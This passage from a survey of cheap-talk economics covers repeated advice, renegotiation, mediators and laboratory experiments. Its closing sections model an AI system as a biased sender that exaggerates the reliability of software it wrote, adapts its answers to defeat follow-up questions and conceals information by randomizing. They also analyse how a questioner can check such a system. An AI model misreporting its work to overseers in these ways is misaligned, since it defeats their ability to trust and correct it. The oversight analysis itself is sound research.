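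Margaria and Smolin call the two parts of such a scheme the communication phase and the adjustment phase. As the players become more patient, the communication phase can last longer. Favorable and unfavorable reports then tend to balance out, so the receiver has to adjust less, and the share of periods in which she makes a fully informed decision approaches one. More generally, the players can come close to any feasible payoffs that give her at least her babbling payoff. The only requirement on preferences is that the information has some value to her.

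The method requires the sender to see the receiver's actions, but the receiver never has to learn whether a report was true. She would generally prefer to skip the adjustment phase, but the threat of permanent babbling deters her. The method would fail if the sender's payoff also depended on the state, because the receiver would then have to rely on his reports to know how much he had received.

The method also works with several senders. In one of Margaria and Smolin's examples, a planner allocates a resource to one of two regions in each period. Its value in each region is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other region, and each region's representative always wants the resource. Without communication, the planner gets an average value of 1/2. In a long relationship, the average can come close to 3/4, the most a fully informed planner could achieve, while each region gets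 the resource half the time.

### When the sender can't see what the receiver does

An adviser doesn't always know whether anyone has followed his advice. A doctor who prescribes a treatment may never learn whether the patient took it. If the sender can't see what the receiver does, he can't punish her for ignoring a quota or skipping an adjustment, so she will do what is best for her in each period.

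Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, study a repeated relationship in which the messages are public, but the quality of the advice and the extent to which the receiver follows it remain private. They show that it is equivalent to cheap talk in which the sender can also "burn money", destroying some of his own payoff to make a message credible. In the repeated relationship, he gives up goodwill, the prospect of favorable treatment later, so he can't burn more than the future relationship is worth. Unlike the results for very patient players, the equivalence holds for any given discount factor.

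The three-period example already works this way. A sender who says "high" must accept two low actions in exchange. The receiver is willing to take them even if the sender can't see what she does, because both actions are equally good for her in those periods. Only the receiver benefits from this communication, though. According to Jain (2026), Kuvalekar and colleagues find in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* that when the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, repetition never raises his highest possible payoff.

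Jain reaches a different conclusion with a less demanding definition of equilibrium. Suppose a sender advises a receiver on many proposals, a third of which are good. The receiver gets 1 if she approves a good proposal or rejects a bad one, and the sender gets 1 whenever she approves. In a single round, she would reject everything. But suppose she lets him recommend two-thirds of the proposals over a long block, and he recommends all the good ones and half of the bad ones. Half of his recommendations are then good, so she is just willing to follow them, and she approves two-thirds of all proposals.

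This is the most the sender could get even if he could commit in advance to a rule for what he discloses, a case economists call Bayesian persuasion. The receiver makes the right decision two-thirds of the time, the same as if she rejected everything, so only the sender benefits.

Kuvalekar and colleagues disagree with Jain about whether the receiver would enforce the quota. Near the end of a block, it may require her to approve a proposal that the sender has advised against, and he couldn't detect a refusal. Kuvalekar and colleagues define equilibrium so that she always takes the best action at that moment, which means she would refuse. Jain requires only that nobody can gain more than a tiny amount on average by deviating, and the receiver gains very little by breaking the quota because it binds in only a small fraction of periods. The result is therefore convincing only for receivers who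 would stick to a rule even when they could occasionally do slightly better by breaking it undetected.

An expert may also advise many people, each of whom consults him once and sees a record of his past advice. More detailed records don't always help. Best and Quigley (2024), in *Persuasion for the long run*, find that when all feedback is public, persuasion often requires punishments that lower payoffs in the normal course of the relationship, even if everyone can check past accuracy perfectly. Publishing only coarse summary statistics, as many websites do, can avoid this loss.

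### Threats that both parties would rather drop

A receiver who ignores a sender forever after a lie hurts herself as well as the sender. In the uniform–quadratic case, each loses an extra 1/12 per period. Kivinen and Kuzmics compare her to a parent who threatens never to believe a child again but doesn't want to follow through. After a lie, both parties would gain by agreeing to start afresh, just as both are tempted to keep talking after a "stop" in a single conversation. A sender who expects a fresh start has little reason to fear the punishment for lying.

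Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore look for equilibria that are weakly renegotiation-proof, a condition that Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin introduced in 1989. An equilibrium fails this test if it ever puts the parties in a position where both would be better off playing as the same equilibrium prescribes after some other history. For very patient players, passing the test essentially comes down to having two suitable punishments:

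- While the receiver punishes the sender, she must do at least as well as she normally does, and he must do worse than normal even if he makes the best of the situation.
- While the sender punishes the receiver, the same must hold with the roles reversed.

The receiver therefore can't get her ideal outcome, in which the sender always tells the truth and she takes her favorite action. Any punishment for him would have to be just as good for her, so it would also have to consist of truthful reports that she believes and acts on. But the sender can gain by lying when she believes him, so this would not punish him.

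The main theorem goes further and shows that her payoff falls short of her ideal by at least a fixed amount, however patient the players are. The theorem assumes that the receiver has a single best action in each state, different from her best action in every other state, and that the sender sometimes prefers one of her other actions. Kivinen and Kuzmics show by example why the first assumption matters. If the receiver has two equally good actions in each state, and the sender strongly dislikes one of them, she can punish him without lowering her own payoff.

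### Honest reports and compromise actions

Kivinen and Kuzmics find that the parties can achieve efficient renegotiation-proof outcomes in which the sender is honest and the receiver doesn't fully exploit what he tells her.

In the example with the proposals, the sender reports honestly, and the receiver follows his report with probability 3/4 and approves regardless with probability 1/4. She makes the right decision 5/6 of the time, and he gets approval half the time. If he lies, she begins a punishment phase. He still reports honestly, but she follows his report only half the time and otherwise rejects. She is still right 5/6 of the time, so she has no reason to end the punishment early. By calling every proposal good during this phase, he could get approval at most half the time, the same as normal.

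The receiver therefore has to make slightly larger concessions than this for the punishment to hurt the sender, and she can approach 5/6 but not reach it. If the sender is honest and the receiver makes no concessions, she is always right, but she has no suitable way to punish a lie.

More frequent conflict doesn't always make the receiver worse off. The parties disagree only about bad proposals. As the share of bad proposals rises from zero to about 59 per cent, the limit on her payoff falls from 1 to about 0.83. It then rises again, because a receiver who knows that nearly all proposals are bad needs advice less.

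In the uniform–quadratic case, the sender reports the exact state θ and the receiver chooses θ + λb, where λ is the share of the bias she concedes. The receiver's loss is λ²b² and the sender's is (1 − λ)²b². She never has to concede more than half. If he punishes her, she can subtract b from the actions he would like and do as well as he does. A punishment that leaves him no worse off than normal can therefore hurt her only if her normal loss is smaller than his.

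To punish the sender, the receiver stops making concessions and sets a ceiling x. She chooses exactly the state he reports if it is below x, and chooses x if it is higher. If he reports honestly during the punishment, her loss is (1 − x)³/3. His best response is to add b to every report until he reaches the ceiling, which gives him a loss of (1 − x + b)³/3 for biases up to about 0.68. At the limit, these losses equal the two parties' normal losses, and the smallest concession λ satisfies

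(1 − λ)^(2/3) − λ^(2/3) = (b/3)^(1/3).

At b = 0.3, λ is about 0.23, so the receiver normally chooses an action about 0.07 above the state. If the sender lies, a punishment phase follows in which the receiver imposes a ceiling of about 0.76. The receiver's loss is 0.0048 in both phases. The sender's loss is normally 0.053, and he can't get it below that in the punishment phase.

Since the receiver knows the exact state, she is tempted to choose θ instead of θ + 0.07. If she does, the sender punishes her by withholding some information, while she has to choose the action that is best for him given what he reveals. For example, he could refuse to distinguish between states below 0.6. He would lose 0.018 per period, less than normal, while she would lose at least 0.018, more than normal.

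The table compares the limit on the receiver's loss, as the players become very patient, with the lowest loss that any communication can achieve when there is only one decision.

| Bias | Share of the bias conceded (λ) | Receiver's loss per period with repeated advice | Lowest loss with one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.0010 | 0.0300 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.0028 | 0.0533 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.0048 | 0.0700 |
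| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.0084 | 0.0833 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.0129 | 0.0833 |
| Very large | close to 0 | 0.0169 | 0.0833 |

With renegotiation, the receiver's loss grows with the expert's bias, whereas under the threat of permanent silence a patient receiver loses nothing at any bias. Even so, renegotiation reduces her gain from the relationship only slightly. At b = 0.3, her loss is less than a tenth of what it would be with the best mediator and a single decision, and it stays far below the babbling loss of 0.0833 however large the bias becomes.

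Kivinen and Kuzmics find that if the sender wants the highest possible action in every state, a more variable state, under a suitable measure of spread, hurts the receiver and helps the sender. A ceiling makes the receiver ignore some high states, which hurts her more when those states lie further out. She can therefore impose only milder punishments and has to concede more in normal times. When the state follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak, her loss in the best efficient equilibrium is about a quarter of her babbling loss.

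### What these equilibria require

Kivinen and Kuzmics first assume that the parties can observe each other's complete strategies after every period. The receiver would learn, for example, what the sender would have said in states that didn't occur. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and show that both parties need only see the actual state, message and action. The main theorem still holds under this weaker assumption, as do the results for the quadratic case and for senders who always want higher actions. The two-action game needs random choices, which a single observed action can't confirm, so for that game they obtain only an approximate result, in which the parties don't renegotiate for very small gains.

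Even the weaker assumption requires the truth to be revealed after every period, which the quota and the account-keeping scheme do not. The results also require the state to be independent across periods, although Kivinen and Kuzmics expect the main ideas to carry over when it is not. Weak renegotiation-proofness is a minimum standard. The gap below the receiver's ideal would remain under any stricter standard, but some of the compromise equilibria might be ruled out.

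Quotas can also rely on threats that both parties would rather drop. In the first quota example, the threat of silence after a breach by the receiver is credible, because the sender gains from that silence and would refuse to start afresh. In the quadratic case, permanent silence hurts both parties, so the quota scheme faces the same objection as the proverb: both would rather start afresh than carry out the threat.

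A receiver avoids this difficulty if she can commit to future decision rules. Fonseca (2023), in *Keeping Experts Honest*, assumes that she can do this but can't pay the expert. Kivinen and Kuzmics describe the paper as a study of a similar problem with a persistent state. In the summary, Fonseca emphasizes a known bias that is the same in every state and noisy signals with two possible values. The main example is a research agency, such as the US National Institutes of Health, that relies on peer reviewers who favor particular methods.

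Fonseca finds that the best rule is for the receiver to stop listening forever, with some probability, after a bad recommendation. An example shows why this helps when the evidence is noisy. Suppose that an honest recommendation looks bad 10 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 40 per cent of the time. The expert gains 1 by lying and loses 10 if he is ignored forever. If the receiver dismisses him with probability one third after each bad-looking recommendation, a lie raises his risk of dismissal by 10 percentage points, which is just enough to deter him. An honest expert then faces a 3.3 per cent risk in each period, rather than the 10 per cent he would face if every bad-looking recommendation led to dismissal.

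## Experiments, and questioning a biased AI system over several turns

People may not find an equilibrium, even though nobody gains by departing from it. In the schemes described so far, they must randomize in exact proportions, fall silent when they would rather talk, and accept a poor decision now for the sake of later ones. Laboratory experiments on mediators and long relationships give some idea of how well people manage this.

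### A mediator who scrambles messages

*Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) compared direct talk with talk through a noisy mediator. The subjects were 456 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Half were senders and half were receivers, and a computer paired them at random in each of 60 rounds. The game has two equally likely states. Each cell of the payoff table gives the sender's payoff first, then the receiver's.

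| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State s | 110, 120 | 10, 0 | 60, 100 |
| State t | 80, 0 | 10, 120 | 130, 90 |

A receiver who knows nothing about the state chooses R, and both players average 95. Both would gain if she could recognise state s and choose L in it. But if she believed every report, she would choose C in state t, so a sender in that state would claim s to get 80 instead of 10. With direct talk, she therefore chooses R in every equilibrium.

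In the mediated sessions, a computer delivered every "t" message unchanged but changed half of the "s" messages to "t". If senders are honest, a receiver who gets "s" knows the state and chooses L. If she gets "t", the state is s with probability 1/3, so R is worth 93.3 to her and C only 80. A sender in state t then has no reason to lie, because honesty gives him 130 for certain, while claiming s would give him an even chance of 80 or 130. In this equilibrium, senders average 107.5 and receivers 100.

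| | Direct talk, first 10 rounds | Direct talk, last 10 rounds | Mediated, first 10 rounds | Mediated, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages in state t | 39% | 12% | 79% | 75% |
| Sender's average payoff | 80.5 | 80.9 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Receiver's average payoff | 84.7 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |

With direct talk, senders were at first more honest than in equilibrium, but most of this honesty disappeared with practice. With a mediator, they were far more honest than with direct talk, though less honest than in the best equilibrium. Messages were claims about the state in some sessions and recommended actions in others, but this made no difference to how people played in the end.

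The receivers did badly throughout. They could have averaged 95 by ignoring every message and choosing R, and in direct talk they earned less than the 90 that R guarantees in either state. Even with the mediator, they chose C after 23 per cent of "t" messages in the last ten rounds. No belief about the senders justifies this choice, because under the mediator's rule the probability of state s is at least one-third after a "t". Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of the players treated the mediated game as if it were direct talk.

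*Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim 2024), an encyclopedia entry that shares its title with the experiment, traces the practical use of such noise to survey design. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed that people who face an embarrassing question roll a die in private. If they roll 1, 2, 3 or 4, they answer "yes" or "no" to whether they have the trait, and if they roll 5 or 6, they answer whether they lack it. If 10 per cent of the population has the trait and everyone is honest, a "yes" raises the chance that a particular person has it only to 18 per cent. The share of "yes" answers still reveals how common the trait is.

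Since the respondent controls the die, this works only if people have some preference for telling the truth. In a laboratory test with a money reward for honesty, Blume and colleagues found that the die made people more truthful, but not fully so. They also describe an experiment on senders who can bind themselves to a rule for what they disclose. More commitment led to more information, but some senders acted as if they couldn't commit at all.

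### A mediator who brought no more peace

The noisy mediator wasn't quite the best possible one. Delivering 70 per cent of the "s" messages would give both players more on average, but would leave the receiver indifferent between R and C after a "t". Blume and colleagues avoided this tie to keep the incentives clear. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) used the theoretically best rule, including the tie it creates.

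Their 144 subjects, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, played a game in which two people divide 100 points. Each player is privately strong or weak. If they can't agree, they fight, and the points shrink to 70. A strong player takes all 70 against a weak one, and two players of the same type split them. Unlike in the expert's problem, both sides have private information. But the mediator helps in a similar way, by blurring what each side learns about the other.

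In one treatment the players sent each other a claim about their strength and then made demands. In another they sent their claims to a computer, which recommended a division or refused to mediate. They could see its rule on a screen. When half of all players are strong, the rule is:

- If both claim to be weak, the computer recommends 50 each.
- If one claims to be strong and the other weak, it recommends 70 and 30 with probability 5/8, and otherwise 50 each.
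- If both claim to be strong, it recommends 50 each half the time and otherwise refuses, which leads to a fight.

If everyone told the truth and accepted every recommendation, there would be peace 87.5 per cent of the time.

The computer made people more honest. The share of weak players who admitted their weakness rose from 31 to 57 per cent, and from 30 to 64 per cent in sessions where only a third of the players were strong. But peace was no more common than with direct talk, and occurred in roughly half of all matches.

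The tie explains part of this failure. Suppose that the computer offers 50 to a strong player who told the truth. If everyone else is honest too, her opponent is strong with probability 4/7, so a fight is worth

4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50,

exactly what she would get by accepting. If one weak player in ten pretends to be strong, a fight is worth 50.3 and she should refuse. The other strong players face the same choice, so once there is any lying, they all refuse every offer of 50 in equilibrium. A tiny amount of dishonesty therefore causes a sudden drop in the predicted frequency of peace.

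In the experiment, strong players who had told the truth refused more than a third of the offers of 50. They should have refused all of them, given how much lying there was, but accepting cost them very little. Casella and colleagues find more generally that subjects' departures from their best choices cost them little individually but led to many more fights.

The conversation with three states has a similar weakness, because it requires two of the sender's types to be exactly indifferent about their first answer. Krishna and Morgan's two-round scheme is more robust, because only the types at the cutoffs are indifferent. A small error in the odds moves the cutoffs slightly and leaves the rest of the scheme intact.

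Casella and colleagues also let subjects play the mediator. These human mediators couldn't commit to refusing, and peace was about 8 percentage points less common than with direct talk. In theory, direct talk can do better if the players share a public random draw, but the experiment didn't provide one. Casella and colleagues believe players can't in practice construct one from their own messages. If they are right, ordinary people would need a device to run the jointly controlled lottery central to Krishna and Morgan's scheme.

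### Partners who could talk first

In Wilson and Vespa's (2020) *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, subjects ended up close to babbling in a repeated game, although honesty was an equilibrium. This is surprising, because the receiver in a long relationship can punish lies, which should encourage honesty more than a noisy channel does.

In each round, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. The sender learns which it is and advises the receiver whether to invest. The receiver can invest none, some or all of her money. With payoffs rescaled so that the highest is 1, the game is as follows.

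| | None | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad investment | 0, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 0 |
| Good investment | 0, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 |

Without information, the receiver invests part of her money, which gives the sender 1/3 and her 2/3. She would do best with an honest sender whose advice she always followed, but the threat of permanent babbling isn't enough to keep him honest. Lying about a bad investment gains him 1 immediately. Honesty gives him only 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 more per round than babbling, and with the experiment's discount factor of 3/4, the future rounds together count three times as much as the present one. He would therefore lose only 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 in future rounds by lying.

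In a compromise that does work, the sender is honest, and the receiver invests fully on good news and partially on bad news. The sender averages 2/3 and the receiver 5/6. A lie would gain the sender 2/3 now but lose him 3 × 1/3 = 1 later, so he stays honest. This compromise has the same form as those Kivinen and Kuzmics derive from renegotiation.

Wilson and Vespa (2019), in *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, give detailed results from the last eight of the fifteen relationships that each subject played:

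| | Fixed partners | Fixed partners who could transfer money | Fixed partners who could chat first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice about bad investments | 26% | 57% | 80% |
| Full investment when the investment is good | 28% | 52% | 86% |
| Partial investment after bad news | 39% | 12% | 73% |

Having a fixed partner made little difference by itself to how often senders lied. Over all the relationships, they lied about 68 per cent of bad investments to a fixed partner and 79 per cent to a stranger, a difference that isn't statistically significant. With a fixed partner, senders who admitted a bad investment in the first round did better in later rounds than those who lied, but not quite well enough to make up for their first-round loss. Over the whole relationship, with later rounds discounted, they averaged 0.41 and the liars 0.43. Receivers who trusted the first recommendation to invest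 also earned less than those who made a partial investment.

Wilson and Vespa tested whether senders lacked a way to show that they meant to be honest. In a further treatment, senders chose in advance what they would say in each state, and receivers saw both choices at the end of the round. Honest advice about bad investments rose to only 32 per cent.

Chatting worked because it let the partners agree on how to divide the gains from honesty. About three-quarters of the 180 coded chats mentioned the compromise, while only about a tenth mentioned the arrangement that is best for the receiver. Usually one partner proposed the compromise and the pair discussed it no further. Mentioning the compromise raised the chance of a perfectly efficient relationship by about 50 percentage points. Only about 7 per cent of the chats that mentioned it included an explicit threat.

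In these chats, the partners talked before there was anything to hide, and agreed on what later messages would mean and how the receiver would respond. The second round in Krishna and Morgan's scheme has a different purpose. Discussing the rules helped these subjects more than merely being able to punish lies.

### An AI system as the sender

Suppose that an AI system has written some software and has information about how reliable the software is. The state is this reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a human questioner decides how much of the software to use without further review. Because of its training, the system tends to favour using more than she would choose if she knew what it knows. This is the expert's problem, with b as the size of that tendency. The model requires only that the sender give the answers that bring the decision closest to the outcome it favours, so the sender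 doesn't need to have feelings.

The questioner needs some idea of the bias, because the cutoffs and the odds of the lottery depend on it. If her estimate is moderately wrong, the two-round scheme can still do slightly better than a single message. Suppose she uses the scheme for b = 0.1 when the true bias is 0.15. The system's cutoffs fall from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.15 and 0.35, and her loss is 0.0369. With one message and the same wrong assumption, her loss would be 0.0371. But when the bias is above 1/8, the useful conversation takes a different form, and above 1/√8 nobody knows of one that works. A questioner who can't tell whether the bias is 0.1 or 0.4 therefore doesn't know which conversation to hold, or whether to hold one.

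The system's attitude to risk matters as much as its bias. If it is trained to treat a miss of 0.3 as only three times as bad as a miss of 0.1, the risk of being cut off deters it too little, and the scheme at b = 0.1 leaves the questioner worse off than a single message does. If the system favours using all of the software, however reliable the software is, a longer conversation doesn't raise the system's best payoff, as with the salespeople and lobbyists.

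### Whether the system adapts to the questions

The limits on cheap talk don't apply to a system with fixed habits. Suppose it answers the first question without regard to what comes next. At b = 0.1, the questioner can then ask whether the state is above 0.2 and always follow up by asking whether it is above 0.4. This reduces her loss to 0.0193, compared with the lowest possible loss of 0.0300 against a sender who expects her questions.

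This advantage shrinks as the system's answers adapt. Suppose the questioner always follows up, and she and the system take turns choosing the best response to each other's latest behaviour. The last column gives her loss after she has responded to the system's latest change.

| Times the system has adapted | States it reports as "below" | States it reports as "above", then "low" | Questioner's expected loss |
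|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.0193 |
| 1 | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.0203 |
| 2 | 0–0.05 | 0.05–0.375 | 0.0232 |
| 3 | 0–0.019 | 0.019–0.35 | 0.0259 |
| 4 | none | 0–0.33 | 0.0281 |
| Eventually | none | 0–0.3 | 0.0308 |

At each step, some low types can get a higher action by saying "above", and the questioner then lowers her response to that answer. By the fourth step no type says "below", and the two questions convey no more information than a single message would. The table doesn't predict how any particular system will learn, but the students in Hong Kong moved in the same direction. As they gained experience with direct talk, the share of honest messages in state t fell from 39 to 12 per cent.

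An AI system might adapt to follow-up questions during training. If training rewarded answers that led people to the decision the system now favours, and those people asked follow-up questions, its first answers may already allow for one, without the system having to reason about the questioner. A follow-up question that works well in an early test may also stop working after further training.

### Restarting until the lottery says "go on"

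A fair draw is easy to arrange with software. The questioner commits to a number in encrypted form, the system then names its own, and they add the two as in the draw with nine numbers. But if the questioner can predict the system's number, she can choose hers to get the result she wants. If the system always names 5, for example, she can continue whenever she likes. A public source of random numbers would avoid this problem.

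It is difficult to make "stop" final when the questioner controls the software. Between two people, silence after "stop" holds because the sender babbles if the receiver tries to continue, and the receiver can't restart the conversation alone. A questioner who controls the software can delete the conversation and begin again. The system then has no record of the "stop", so it can't respond to it by babbling.

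At b = 0.1, a single lottery stops the talk with probability 4/9, or 44 per cent. If the questioner restarts once after a "stop", the chance that she must decide without a second answer falls to (4/9)², or about 20 per cent, and if she restarts twice, to about 9 per cent. The scheme improves on a single message only if this chance is at least about 18 per cent. If the system's answers take the restarts into account, one restart therefore removes nearly all the gain, and two make the scheme worse than a single message. With unlimited restarts, she always reaches the second question, and more low types exaggerate, as in the table above.

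A known limit on restarts would save the scheme. If the questioner can make only ten attempts, a lottery that comes up "stop" with probability 0.92 each time will do so all ten times with probability 4/9, which restores the original incentives. But she can't enforce the limit on herself, so either someone else has to control access to the system or the decision has to fall due before she can start again. The system's answers must also reflect the real limit. The system can't tell whether this questioner will keep her word, so its answers depend on how questioners behaved in the conversations that shaped them.

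Without the second round, the questioner is only slightly worse off when the bias is b = 0.1, but much worse off at b = 0.25, where one message conveys nothing.

Other schemes fail for the same reason. The sender must remember what the receiver did in order to punish her for breaking a quota, disobeying his advice or failing to pay. If she can erase that memory, she escapes the punishment, and promises that depend on the punishment are no longer credible.

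### Asking the same question again

A questioner can also restart the conversation to ask the same question again. She learns nothing new if the system always gives the same answer in the same state, but if its answers are random, repeating the question can remove the uncertainty that the equilibrium depends on.

In Blume and colleagues' mediated game, one repetition is enough to break the honest equilibrium. Suppose the receiver can have the sender's message delivered twice, with fresh noise each time. After two "t" messages, the probability of state s is 1/5 instead of 1/3. Action C is then worth 96 to her and R only 92, so she chooses C. A sender in state t now gets 10 by telling the truth, so he would rather claim s.

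Repeated questioning can also undermine the three-state conversation. On tails the sender gives a vague report that points to the true state three-quarters of the time. A questioner who could draw that report nine times and follow the majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time. She would then choose A or E instead of B or D, and the sender's payoff would be 1 instead of 3. He is willing to deny state 3 because he expects the higher payoff.

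Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal what a system conceals by randomizing its answers, if the system hasn't adapted to repeated questioning. Once it adapts, random answers no longer protect its information, and it does better to give the same vague or misleading answer every time.

### When a second opinion makes the first one worse

*The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, by Thordal-Le Quement, studies a related problem in which the receiver can consult several experts one after another. Each expert knows the state, but the receiver doesn't know which experts share her interests and which always want the highest possible action. An expert doesn't know whether anyone has answered before him. Because the receiver can't commit to asking only one expert, she can end up with worse information.

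In a simple example, the state is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the receiver wants her action to equal the state, and consulting an expert costs nothing. If she can commit to asking only once, honest experts report the exact state and biased ones always say "1". If 90 per cent of experts are honest, she chooses 0.75 after hearing "1", and her expected loss is 0.142.

Now suppose the receiver can ask a second expert. She does so only after hearing "1", because only an honest expert says "0" or "−1". If a biased expert says "1" in state −1, the second expert will probably be honest and contradict him, and she will choose −1. If he says "0", she stops asking and chooses 0, which he prefers to −1. So he would say "0", and she could no longer trust that answer.

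The equilibrium that survives has only two messages. Honest experts say truthfully whether the state is −1, biased experts always say that it isn't, and the receiver consults a second expert if the first says it isn't. Her loss is 0.174, more than if she could ask only once. She does better with two vague opinions than with one precise opinion when honest experts are scarcer, but when more than about 87 per cent are honest, she would gain by giving up the second consultation.

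As in the restarted conversation, the receiver's freedom to ask again hurts her. In Thordal-Le Quement's model, a second expert helps because he may be honest when the first wasn't. Asking the same AI system twice doesn't provide that benefit, because the second copy has the same bias. Systems from different developers are closer to separate experts, if their biases differ.

### Answers that the questioner can check

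A questioner may learn a lot over several turns because she can check the answers, rather than through joint lotteries. If she asks for a proof, a source or a test that she can run herself, the answer is no longer cheap talk. When the sender can prove the state, one message can be enough to reveal everything, however large the bias, if she is suitably suspicious when the proof is missing. Extra turns can still help her understand the proof or find a gap in it.

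Contradictions are less reliable evidence. In the model, a sender who lies picks another type and gives all the answers that type would give, so his story never contradicts itself. Cross-examination catches only senders who can't do this consistently. An AI system might contradict itself because it makes mistakes, or because the questioner puts related questions to separate copies that can't coordinate their answers. She would have to establish whether the system has these limits, and a more capable system may contradict itself less without being more honest.

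Discovering the truth later helps if lying has consequences. Suppose b = 0.1 and the questioner believes every report. If she never checks, the sender's best exaggeration reduces his loss by b², or 0.01. If she checks one report in ten and otherwise acts on what she hears, a lie reduces his loss by at most 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 on average. She catches a lie only a tenth of the time, so to deter lying, the penalty must be at least 0.09. Ignoring his report on one later question increases his loss by only 1/12, or 0.083, so she would have to ignore him on two.

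The threat of losing influence later deters an AI system from lying only if its answers depend on what happens after the conversation, not just on the decision at hand. Its developer could instead use discovered lies to train it not to lie, but the training would have to reduce lying in general, not just the kinds of lies that checks tend to catch. Even among people, discovery alone may not be enough to prevent lying. In Wilson and Vespa's experiment, receivers could compare each recommendation with the true state after the round, but in the basic version with fixed partners, senders still lied about most bad investments.

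The questioner can also benefit from controlling the system. She may be able to decide which documents it sees and in what order, as in Ivanov's sequential tests. Such tests help the receiver far more than extra rounds of talk with a fully informed sender, but they require that the system can't infer the rest from what it has already seen. She could also have a program turn the system's answers into decisions by a fixed rule that she can't override. Such a program acts like a binding arbitrator and can serve her better than any mediator. But if she can change the program after reading the answer, she faces the same temptation as after a "stop".
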